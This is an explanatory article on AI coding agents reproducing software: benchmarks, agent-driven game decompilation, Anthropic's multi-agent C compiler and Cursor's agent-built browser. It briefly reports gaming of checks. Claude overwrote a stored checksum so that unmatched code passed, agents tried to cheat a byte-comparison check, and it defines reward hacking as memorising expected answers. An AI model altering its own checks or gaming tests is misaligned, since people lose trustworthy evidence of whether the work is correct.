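# Can AI Agents Rebuild Complex Software, and Does the Code Hold Up?

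## What it means for an AI to reproduce a software system

Reproducing a software system means writing new code that does what an existing program does. Programmers have long done this by hand, usually to move an old program to a newer language or to replace one whose code they do not have. Coding agents now do it too. These are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until they judge the task done.

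Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, Python or Go. A codebase is all the source code that a team maintains as one unit. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates the source code into an executable, the file that the computer runs. People cannot easily read an executable, so someone who has only that file can run the program and watch what it does, but cannot see the source code.

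*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an executable, called the reference program, and its user documentation, but no source code or internet connection. The agent must write new source code and a script that compiles it. It may choose any language and internal design, but the copy must match the reference program's externally visible behavior. For the same input, it must print the same text, leave the same files on the disk and end with the same exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

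Most of the programs in such tasks are command-line programs, which a user runs by typing a line of text and which usually print text in response. With a hypothetical program called "members", for example, a sports club's secretary could type "members list" to see the names of the club's members. A computer can compare the original's output with the copy's character by character, and *MirrorCode*, a set of rebuilding tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, requires an exact match. Websites and phone apps are harder to compare. In *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026), the agent sees only the screen's pixels and works with pointer and keyboard, and a judge has to decide from screen images whether the copy behaves like the original.

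A specification, such as a manual or a list of requirements, describes what a program should do. A test suite is a collection of automatic checks that run the program, or part of it, on given inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suites can be far larger than the program they test. The database engine SQLite had about 155,800 lines of source code in May 2023 and 590 times as much test code. Even a suite that large can't check every input the program might receive.

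### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a codebase, it needs a harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and controls when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's agent Codex works. The harness first builds a prompt, a text containing the user's request, general instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model produces a message without requesting another tool call.

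Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user asking the coding agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error output goes into the prompt and the agent tries again.

The weak point of the loop is how it ends. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, and the user gets back something that Claude "believes works". That belief is only as reliable as the checks the agent could run along the way. It is therefore very important for the agent to have an oracle, meaning anything that can automatically check whether an output is right. The reference program can serve as one, because the agent can run both programs on the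 same input and compare the outputs.

An agent is also limited by how much text its model can take in at once, called the context window. Every file the agent reads and every command output uses up some of that space. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. This hardly matters for a five-line fix, but in a rebuild that runs for days, the agent works much of the time from summaries of its earlier work and whatever it saved in files.

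### From one function to a system that people maintain for decades

"AI can write software" covers jobs from about thirty lines of code to more than forty million.

At the small end of the range, an AI model writes a single function, a named piece of code that does one job, such as turning a date into text. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,324 functions from real projects as tasks, with an average length of 29 lines. The model gets the function's name, its inputs and a description, and the surrounding code already works.

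A fix usually begins with an issue, a written report that something is wrong. A programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, review it and merge or reject it. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines a widely used set of 500 such fixes. Annotators had guessed that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Fixes in the quickest group change five lines on average. The guesses may be low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" fixes, the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

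A new feature is much larger than a fix. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average fix in the wider SWE-bench collection is 33 lines across 1.7 files, while the average feature in its own collection is 790 lines across 15.7 files. It excludes features of 100 lines or fewer, so the typical feature in everyday work is probably smaller than this average.

An agent rebuilding a whole program also has to make decisions that were already made for it in smaller tasks, such as which language to use, how to divide the code into files, and how to store the data. The 200 programs in *ProgramBench* have medians of 8,635 lines of code, 50 files, and 7.9 years of age. They range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, so the term "whole program" indicates little about the size of a task. Estimates of the human effort are also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without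 AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, and months to rebuild the most complex programs in its set.

Some systems never reach a final version. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 40 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Corbet (2026) reported on the news site LWN that the kernel's 6.19 release alone included 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers. An exact copy of that release would be out of date by the next one. Most of the work on such software is changing what already exists. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites older literature that puts maintenance at 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

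### How one change breaks other parts

A large program is hard to reproduce partly because of its length, and partly because its parts rely on each other, often on details that nobody wrote down. If it were a thousand unrelated functions of 29 lines each, each function would be a separate small job.

Suppose that "members" stores every date as text with the year first, so that 9 March 2024 is 2024-03-09. One function takes care of this. The secretary would rather see 09-03-2024, so a programmer changes that function, converts the dates already in the database and checks that new ones come out the right way. They do. But three other parts of the program now go wrong:

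- **Sorting.** The program sorts dates as text, character by character. That gave the right order only because the year came first. Now 02-11-2025 lands ahead of 09-03-2024, although it is more than a year later.
- **Export.** The program writes the list to a file for the treasurer, whose spreadsheet has American settings and reads 09-03-2024 as September 3.
- **Backup.** Every night the program copies the records that have changed since the previous backup. It keeps the date of that backup in a separate file, still with the year first, and compares the two dates as text. A record from 09-03-2024 now counts as older than a backup from 2024-03-08, because 0 comes before 2, and the program skips it. Records that change on the 21st of a month or later still get through, so a programmer who happens to test the backup on the 25th will find nothing wrong.

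None of this produces an error message. A change that breaks something that used to work is called a regression, and Chen and colleagues define it as a test that passed before the change and fails after it. A test for sorting by date in the "members" suite would alert the programmer to the sorting problem within seconds, but if no test covers the backup, the club won't discover that problem until it needs the backup.

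For a long time, most tests of AI models asked for one standalone function at a time. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) points out that such tasks under-represent data that several parts of a program share and the ways those parts affect each other. An agent that rebuilds "members" from the executable has to deal with both. It may store dates in any form, as long as sorting, export and backup give the same results as in the original, and it can learn what the backup does only by running it or reading about it in the manual.

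### Four separate claims

When a company or a researcher announces that an AI has rebuilt a program, the announcement can mean any of these:

1. The copy behaves like the original.
2. The agent made it quickly and cheaply.
3. People can understand its code and change it.
4. It causes few failures in use.

Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false, but people often confuse them and treat evidence for the first as evidence for all four.

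Even if an agent's copy of "members" matches the original on everything anyone tries, using the agent may have been a poor choice. It might have run for five weeks, needed an engineer to restart it most mornings, and cost more than hiring a programmer to do the job by hand.

"Everything that anyone tries" is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because it depends on who does the trying. Researchers therefore often split the tests into visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, and held-out tests, which it never sees and which are used only to score the finished program. Without this split, an agent could get a perfect score by storing the expected answers. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

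Suppose the agent produces a working copy cheaply in an afternoon, but the code is a single file of 6,000 lines. The instructions for writing a date are repeated in forty places, each version slightly different. No user would notice, but when the secretary asks for dates with the day first, a programmer has to find all forty. Chen and colleagues point out that a brittle fix and clean, extensible code can pass the same tests, and that the difference shows only once the code has to change. Researchers try to detect this difference earlier by measuring code length, duplication and branching.

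Clear code can also fail. Suppose the copy is short and tidy enough for any programmer to read in a morning. The original ran on the secretary's laptop, for one user at a time, but the club puts the copy on a server. Two people save a new member in the same second, and one record overwrites the other. The original had the same flaw, but nobody had ever used it in a way that exposed it. Small changes to existing code carry a similar risk. Brand and Denain note that a fix can pass every test that comes with it and still add a bug that no test covers.

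Nor does a later claim guarantee an earlier one. Plenty of code that programmers dread opening has run for years without trouble.

So each claim needs its own evidence, and some of it takes much longer to gather. A score means little without knowing what the agent could check its work against and how the build ran, because an engineer who wrote the tests or stepped in every day did part of the job. Researchers can then measure how much of the original's behaviour the copy reproduces, how much time and money that took, and whether the copy still works on inputs outside the visible tests. Next, they can assess whether agents and people can extend the code, and whether maintainers would merge it. Evidence of failures comes last because people have to use software for a while before they know how often it breaks. It appears initially as bugs found after a merge, and later in the records of companies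 that rely on AI-written code.

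## What the original program gives the agent to check against

Copying a program is easier than designing one because somebody has already made the decisions. Suppose a programmer writes "members" from scratch to list people alphabetically. The club's secretary may want Anna de Vries under V while the treasurer wants her under D, and until they agree, no test can show whether the program is right. An agent that copies an existing "members" doesn't have this problem. If the original lists her under D, then D is correct, even if everyone at the club would prefer V. For the same reason, a faithful copy includes the original's bugs.

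How easily the agent can find out what the original does depends on the material it gets.

### From source code to a one-line description

The original's source code is the most informative material. An agent that translates it into another language can read the line that compares two names and any comments the programmers left. The code determines what the program does with every input, but the agent still has to reproduce each detail in a language with different rules. The reverse-engineering blog Hooked on Mnemonics Worked for Me lists the mistakes models make when they translate C code recovered from an executable. Several involve the size of numbers. Adding 1 to the largest unsigned 32-bit number, 4,294,967,295, gives 0 in C but 4,294,967,296 in Python, so a calculation that relied on the 0 goes wrong. The models often handled the parts that looked hard but failed on details like this.

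An agent with only the executable can add the name de Vries and look at the list. It can reliably find out how the program handles any input it thinks to try, but if it never tries a name with an accent, it won't learn what the original does with one. It can also use a disassembler, a tool that turns the executable into assembly, a readable notation for the processor's instructions. The assembly contains everything the program does, but the compiler has dropped the comments and usually the variable and function names, and a single line of source code may have become ten instructions.

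A conformance suite is a public set of tests for whether a program follows a standard, such as the definition of a programming language. Agents that wrote a C compiler for Anthropic, for example, could use existing test suites. With a suite, the agent doesn't have to think up inputs, but the tests cover only the cases their authors thought of. If no test includes a name like de Vries, the agent can sort that name either way and still pass them all.

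Documentation leaves more behavior unspecified. The manual for "members" might describe the output only as a list "in alphabetical order". Manuals describe normal use, and few give the exact wording of every error message or explain what happens when the disk is full. An agent with only the manual would have to guess these details, but one that also has the executable, as in *ProgramBench*, can read what a command is for and then run it to see them.

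An agent given a prose description, such as "make a shooter like Call of Duty", decides nearly everything itself. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) describes playable demos that people made with language models, many resembling popular shooters. In September 2026, a user of the social network X showed *Fallout: New York*, a browser game in the style of the Fallout series, and advertised its quests and dialogue trees. Gach (2026) reports in *Activision And Bethesda Crackdown On GenAI MW2 And Fallout Projects* that the developer gave it up within days, after what appeared to be a legal threat from the series' owner, Bethesda. Players could judge whether the game looked and felt like Fallout, but nobody could check whether its quests were correct, because there is no original *Fallout: New York* to compare them with.

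A model's training data may also include the original program's source code, so the model may draw on code it wasn't given for the task. This problem is known as contamination.

### Matching decompilation

Decompilation means turning an executable back into source code. Hobbyists who do this with old video games often aim for a match, which is source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, explains how he does it with *Snowboard Kids 2*, a racing game whose developers wrote it in C:

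1. Work out which compiler the developers used, and with which settings. From patterns in the instructions and some trial and error, Lewis settled on an old version of a compiler called GCC.
2. Disassemble the game and pick one function.
3. Write a C function that does what the assembly does.
4. Compile it with the old compiler and compare the result with the original, instruction by instruction. A script gives the match as a percentage.
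5. Find a place where the two differ, change the C code there and compile again. Lewis has his agents save every attempt in a new file, so that a bad idea can't spoil a good earlier version.
6. At 100%, add the function to the project, build the whole game and check that it is still identical to the original.

One of Lewis's examples is a function that takes a number and passes it to another function, or passes 4 if the number is smaller than 4. Its first instruction reserves 24 bytes of memory. If an agent's version uses an extra variable, the compiler may reserve 32 bytes instead, and the comparison fails even though the function does the same thing. Many versions of the function would work, but the agent has to find one that compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original.

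A byte-for-byte match gives far more certainty than a test suite. If the bytes are identical, the processor carries out the same instructions, so the copy behaves like the original on every input, including those nobody thought to test. A failed match gives much less information, because code can work without matching. The finished code of *Snowboard Kids 2* contains a few scraps of assembly to make the bytes match, and Lewis writes that the game would generally work just as well without them.

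According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, matching suits agents because they can run a pass/fail check repeatedly without a person grading their work. The work also consists of thousands of small pieces, so an agent that gets stuck on one function can try the next without losing the ones it has already matched.

In 2025 Lewis was still choosing the functions himself and calling in agents when he got stuck, and he thought fully automatic decompilation was a long way off. He later automated the process with a script, which he describes in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. The script picks the function that looks easiest, starts Claude with instructions to give up if more than ten attempts bring no progress, and then picks another. It could run for more than eight hours without him, and he made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three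 months. A chart described by the blogger Willison shows the matched share of the game rising from 20% to 25% between 3 September and 17 November, and then to 45% by 2 December. Lewis started using a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about the same time as the script, so the chart doesn't show how much each contributed. The script also took the easy functions first, which makes the early progress look better than it would otherwise.

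In January 2026, Lewis got stuck at about 75%, with the hard functions still to do. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* reports that Claude more or less gave up at once on functions of more than 1,000 instructions, and that graphics and matrix calculations confused it. For months, neither he nor Claude had been able to decompile one function of only 86 instructions, which calculates an inverse square root. He eventually reached 100%, a little under two years after he started. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, he credits newer models and other volunteers, several of whom worked on the final ten functions. He then decompiled the first *Snowboard Kids*, which he says took only 84 days. Better models probably explain some of the speedup, but by then he also had his tools and two years of practice.

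Even this oracle is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Lewis's project checks each new build against a stored checksum, a short code calculated from the original game's bytes. When Claude couldn't get one function to match, it replaced the checksum. Lewis had to throw away all the work done after that, and he now blocks changes to the checksum.

A match also doesn't make the code easier to understand. Lewis complains that Claude's matches are often "byte-perfect but ugly", with tangled jumps and awkward temporary variables. He says such code is hardly better than assembly for anyone who wants to modify the game. Many functions in the finished project still have machine-generated names. A reader also can't tell from the C version of the function that never passes on less than 4 why the minimum has to be 4.

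### A Call of Duty game in three months

The largest of these projects with published figures also shows the risk of working without a check. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes how he and a few others spent three months having agents decompile "a popular first-person shooter". He doesn't name the game, but Gach identifies it as the PC version of *Modern Warfare 2*, a Call of Duty game from 2009. The group wanted readable C++ code that behaved like the original. At first they also wanted to fix bugs and security problems and make the game easier to run on other systems.

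In the first month the team ran four agents: three to decompile functions and one to review the results. The agents talked to each other and to the humans in a chat channel. They tended to lose track of their instructions, so an hourly timer prompted them to reread the instructions. After four weeks the team had decompiled about 80% of the game. The game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps.

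The group took this as a sign that the code was good. It was easy to read, but Heumann found it "semantically wrong", meaning it didn't do what the original did. The agents had got data types wrong, made up some logic and left out other logic as unnecessary. Where the original read its settings directly from memory, they had built lookup tables that were orders of magnitude slower.

The reviewer hadn't noticed because nobody had told it what counted as correct, even though it had the original game to compare with. The group also wanted improvements, so any difference from the original might be deliberate, and when another agent had left a comment justifying a difference, the reviewer accepted it. Comparing a copy with the original can show whether it is faithful but not whether a change is an improvement, and the agents had been trying to copy the game and improve it at the same time.

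The group postponed the improvements and added an automatic check that compares each function with the original. At first, the agents tried to cheat this check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. By October 2026, the new code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte.

That leaves about 16% that exist in the new code but compile to different bytes. Some may work perfectly and others may contain the same kinds of mistakes as in the first month, but the byte comparison can't distinguish them. The main evidence that this part of the game works is that people have played it. On 30 September, when 17 agents were working in parallel, Heumann wrote on X that the game was "fully playable" and that almost all visible bugs were gone. Outsiders can't easily check this. Gach reports that a copyright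 complaint took down Heumann's video of the game, and that the site said to host the code was no longer reachable.

Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. He puts the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000. The larger figure, which comes to between 29 and 42 cents per million tokens, is probably what the same work would cost at pay-per-token prices. Those prices matter more to a company than to a hobbyist with a flat-rate plan. Much of the token count is probably text that the models read repeatedly, since the prompt goes back to the model after every tool call. Neither cost appears to include the group's own time, and Heumann says that they spent much of the first month just improving their setup.

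### Years of volunteer work, and the end of decomp.dev

Several well-known games reached decompilation milestones in the autumn of 2026, among them *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved*. TechSpot points out that many of the projects in the headlines build on five or six years of volunteer work, and that AI is mostly finishing the last part, where such projects used to stall. Lewis found that Claude did much better on a function when it could see a similar one that had already been matched, so every function that volunteers finished may have made the remaining ones easier.

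Some of those volunteers are unhappy about the result. Many projects used the website decomp.dev to report how much of each game they had matched. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter as saying that AI can speed up decompilation considerably, with proper guidance and code review, but that it has "broken" the community side of the work. People were copying unfinished projects and having AI complete them, without contributing anything useful to the originals. Others raced to release barely working PC versions while the volunteers were still decompiling the game. Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly human work.

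People also disagree about what decompilation is for. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter says that the main purpose was always research, and objects to people using "decomp" to mean a PC version. A game can run on a PC without being decompiled, because static recompilation tools translate the machine instructions automatically and don't need readable source code. Read Only Memo's *decompilation projects and n64 recompiled list* also notes that some games have been completely decompiled, but that nobody has yet made them playable from the new code.

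Encounter designed decomp.dev to make a game of raising the percentage, and now calls it a "hollow numbers game". A person who spent an evening matching a function usually understood it by the end, so the percentage also roughly showed how well people understood the game's code. An agent can raise the percentage overnight without anyone learning how the code works.

But AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, researchers watched 24 novices and 24 experts analyse two executables. With help from a language model, the novices' rate of comprehension nearly doubled and matched that of the experts, who gained little.

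### Clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office

Also in October, AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office began to appear. The originals usually cost hundreds of dollars a year. Koebler calls the clones "mostly-functional".

"Mostly functional" means only that some unknown share of the program seems to work. It is the kind of thing a person says after using a program for a while without serious trouble. The description leaves out how many features work, which documents someone opened, and whether the results matched the original's. Byte equality is a stricter standard because it means that a function does the same thing on every input.

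The clones of Photoshop and Word are new programs, so it would be unfair to expect them to compile to the same instructions as the originals. But anyone with a subscription can use the original as an oracle for a less strict test, which is whether the two programs produce the same output. They could convert 1,000 Word documents to PDF in both programs and count the pages that differ, or apply the same filter to the same photos and compare the pixels. TechSpot mentions that this kind of comparison also works for the batch jobs that banks run on old software, since the old and new systems should produce the same output. If a clone got 940 of the 1,000 documents right, its users would have some idea of how common its faults were, and could look at the other 60 to see what went wrong.

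Heumann's first month shows why a general impression isn't enough. His game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and many people would have called it mostly functional. Office software is harder still to judge, because most people use only a small part of Word, and different people use different parts. A clone could handle letters and school essays perfectly but lose the tracked changes in a contract, and a lawyer might not notice until after signing it.

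## Large builds by teams of agents: a C compiler and two web browsers

A single coding agent does one thing at a time, which is slow when a program has hundreds of parts. A team of agents can work on many parts at once, but the agents have to avoid undoing each other's work. Most human programmers handle the same problem with Git, a tool that keeps a shared copy of the codebase and its history. Each programmer works on a private copy and sends finished changes, called commits, to the shared one. If two people have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide which version to keep.

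Early in 2026, two companies let teams of agents work this way for days with nobody directing them. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, and agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote a web browser. Both companies published the code, so other people could try it.

### Sixteen agents and a folder of text files

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. It had to accept the same commands as GCC, a free compiler in development since 1987, and compile the Linux kernel. Carlini specified a few parts of the design and left the rest to the agents.

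The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. Carlini reports that the compiler has 100,000 lines of code. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports an outside count of 106,000 lines in 351 files.

To keep the agents going, Carlini wrote a short script that starts a new session whenever the old one ends. (Claude once broke the loop by accident, with a command that shut down the script itself.) Each agent had its own copy of the code and no internet connection, and worked as follows:

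1. The agent chooses a task and adds a text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. This file is a lock, which tells the other agents to leave the task alone.
2. If another agent has just claimed the same task, Git rejects the second file, and the agent chooses something else.
3. The agent does the work, merges the other agents' latest changes into its own copy, sends its commit to the shared copy and deletes the lock.
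4. A new session begins, with an empty context window.

No agent was in charge, and the agents couldn't message each other. In most cases, Claude took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Each session started with no memory of the previous ones, so he told the agents to keep notes on their progress. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Claude could usually resolve them. A few agents had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation, or criticizing the design from a Rust programmer's point of view.

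### How the tests steered the agents

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback the agents received. An agent works to pass the tests, so a gap in them can lead it to spend hours on the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried to compile well-known open-source programs, and added tests for the kinds of mistakes he saw Claude make. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks to block commits that did this.

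A calculation by Shape of Code shows why it helps to test a large program in pieces. If each of the 351 files had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A group of 11 files would have about a 31% chance, and with a test that can recognize a correct group, 13 attempts would give a 99% chance of getting at least one. Real mistakes aren't independent, and real tests miss some of them, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but without tests along the way an agent would have almost no chance of getting a program this size right.

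The tests also had to suit a language model. Long printouts fill up the context window, so Carlini's tests printed a few lines and saved the details in a file. Claude can't track how much time has passed, and would spend hours running tests instead of fixing anything, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

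This worked well while there were many separate failures. Each agent took a different failing test, and once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program. Then they started on the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script could give some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. For example, if Claude's compiler handles 100 files and the kernel crashes, the script gives 50 of them to GCC. If the kernel still crashes, at least one of the other 50 is at fault, and a few more rounds lead to a single file. Each agent had a different selection,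 so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Finding pairs of files that failed only in combination took a further search.

Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention". This fairly describes who wrote the compiler's code, but when all 16 agents were stuck, Carlini worked out why and built the tool that let them make progress again.

### What the compiler could do

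The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor. It could also compile SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game *Doom*, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

Carlini describes several shortcomings of the compiler. When an x86 PC starts up, it first runs a small piece of 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this part instead. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one executable, because Claude's versions still had bugs. Programs built with Claude's compiler ran more slowly than programs built with GCC with all its optimizations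 switched off. Carlini thought the compiler's Rust code was reasonable but far from what an expert would write.

He tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### "Hello world does not compile"

Programmers traditionally try out a new language or compiler with a program that prints a short greeting. Within hours of the release, someone reported that Claude's compiler couldn't compile this program on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, even though the project's instructions used it as the example. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the complaint drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

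The cause was a fixed list of folders. Almost every C program relies on header files, which describe the functions it can use, and some of these files come with the compiler. Claude's compiler used GCC's copies and looked for them only in the folders for GCC versions 10 to 14, but the newest Linux systems had version 15. A day after the release, figitaki (2026), in *Fix #1*, proposed adding the folders for versions 15 and 16. Other users replied that this still wouldn't work on their systems, and that the compiler shouldn't have a fixed list at all. At the beginning of March, Anthropic had not merged the fix.

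In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) reports similar shortcuts after reading the code. Lattner started the compiler project LLVM, GCC's main rival, and wrote its C compiler, Clang. He complains that the optimizer rereads assembly text instead of using the compiler's structured internal version of the program. The part that reads C code handles errors badly. He also thinks the compiler can't handle system headers in general and has what its tests need written directly into it. The "hello world" error occurred inside a system header, so the compiler evidently reads some of them. But a fixed list of folders is the same sort of shortcut, since it works on the machine where the tests ran and fails on a newer one. Lattner concludes that the compiler won't generalize well beyond its test suite.

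Lattner was impressed overall. He calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", the sort that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, but he found nothing new in it. Its structure and even the names of its internal instructions resemble LLVM's, and he writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the people who write the copy have never seen the original's code, but Lattner is sure that Claude's training data included the code of both compilers. He doesn't mind this, since he learned from GCC when he wrote Clang, but he mentions that other people found headers and utility code in Claude's compiler that strongly resemble existing ones. The compiler is good evidence that a model can build a large program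 of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it can build one for which no open-source version exists.

### Tests by outsiders

Lattner's prediction about generalization can be checked with tools that generate random C programs nobody has seen before. Regehr's research group developed two of them, YARPGen and Csmith (Regehr, 2026). YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print. Csmith can't, so a tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares the results. Someone had already reported that Claude's compiler miscompiled 5 of 101 YARPGen programs and 14 of 101 Csmith programs, producing executables that calculated the wrong thing without giving an error message.

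Regehr ran YARPGen himself, reduced each failure to a few lines of C and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. One bug involved negative constants. In C, −8 converted to an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8. After 11 fixes, Regehr let YARPGen run overnight, and about 200,000 programs produced no errors. He did the same with Csmith and got the same result.

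Lattner was right about the compiler that Anthropic released. It passed 99% of the tests in most suites but failed on 5% to 14% of unfamiliar programs. The faults were easy to repair, though, at least in the part of C that Regehr's tools cover. He had thought it quite possible that the agents had specialized the design so much for its tests that nobody could repair it, but 11 small changes were enough. He expects more bugs outside that part of C. He also points out that these were the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the definition of C carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

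Outsiders also measured speed and got very different numbers. The largest slowdown comes from a test on harshanu.space. A set of 42 database operations took 10.3 seconds with SQLite compiled by GCC without optimizations, and 2 hours and 6 minutes with SQLite compiled by Claude's compiler, 737 times as long. A single query took up almost all of that time (7,432 seconds), and without it the slowdown would be roughly tenfold.

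The author's explanation for the slow query doesn't account for how slow it was. He estimates that each step takes about four times as long, and two or three times longer again because of inefficient memory use, and says that this builds up over a billion steps. But if every step takes 12 times as long, the whole query takes 12 times as long, however many steps it has, and this one took 158,000 times as long. GCC's version finished it in 0.047 seconds, far too short for a billion steps, so the two versions probably searched the data in different ways. The slow version still gave the right answer, so it would have passed a test that checked only the answer.

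Other measurements are less extreme. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* reads like an April Fools' joke but contains real results for eight programs from a standard benchmark. On average, they lost more than 70% of their speed compared with GCC, so they took over three times as long, and one kept crashing on an Arm processor. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that, for one small program, Claude's compiler was 12% better than GCC without optimizations but 2.76 times slower than GCC with optimizations. A user could expect most programs to run several times slower than usual, and a few to do much worse.

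The claim about Linux also depends on the setup. In a test described on harshanu.space, Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of a kernel for an ordinary PC without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and the build produced no working kernel. Carlini had used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration, which may explain the difference.

### FastRender: planners, workers and a judge

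Cursor's browser, FastRender, came out a few weeks before the compiler. Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that his team first tried something close to Carlini's system. All agents were equal, and each claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. The team then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's change if another agent had edited the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

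Locks were enough to coordinate Carlini's 16 agents, perhaps because each task had its own file. An agent that found a task taken could move straight to another, whereas Lin's agents spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents also had a long list of failing tests to choose from, so they needed less planning.

Lin's next system had separate roles:

- **Planners** study the code and create tasks. A planner can start further planners for particular areas.
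- **Workers** take one task each, finish it and send in the result, without talking to other workers.
- **A judge** decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle then starts fresh, which helps against agents drifting off course.

The team also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because the others had to wait for it.

The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of Rust. Willison (2026) interviewed Lin about the project in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running, around 300 to a machine, and they made thousands of commits an hour. Most commits caused no merge conflict, because the planners had divided the work so that it rarely overlapped. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, though Lin could stop them.

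The agents got feedback mainly from the official web standards, which Lin had put in the same folder as the code, and from screenshots that the model could compare with a correct image of the page. The Rust compiler also helped by rejecting many kinds of mistakes. But Lin didn't require every commit to compile, because the agents would have had to wait for each other. He let small errors through and says other agents usually fixed them within a few commits, so the number of errors stayed about the same.

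The disadvantage of this policy is that the shared copy may not compile at any given moment. When Cursor announced the browser in mid-January 2026, the project's automatic build checks were failing, and there were no instructions for building it. Many people doubted that it worked at all. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's, reports that Cursor fixed these problems within days. He then compiled the browser and opened two pages. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated next to one. His own blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark was repeated several times. Willison was very impressed, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser.

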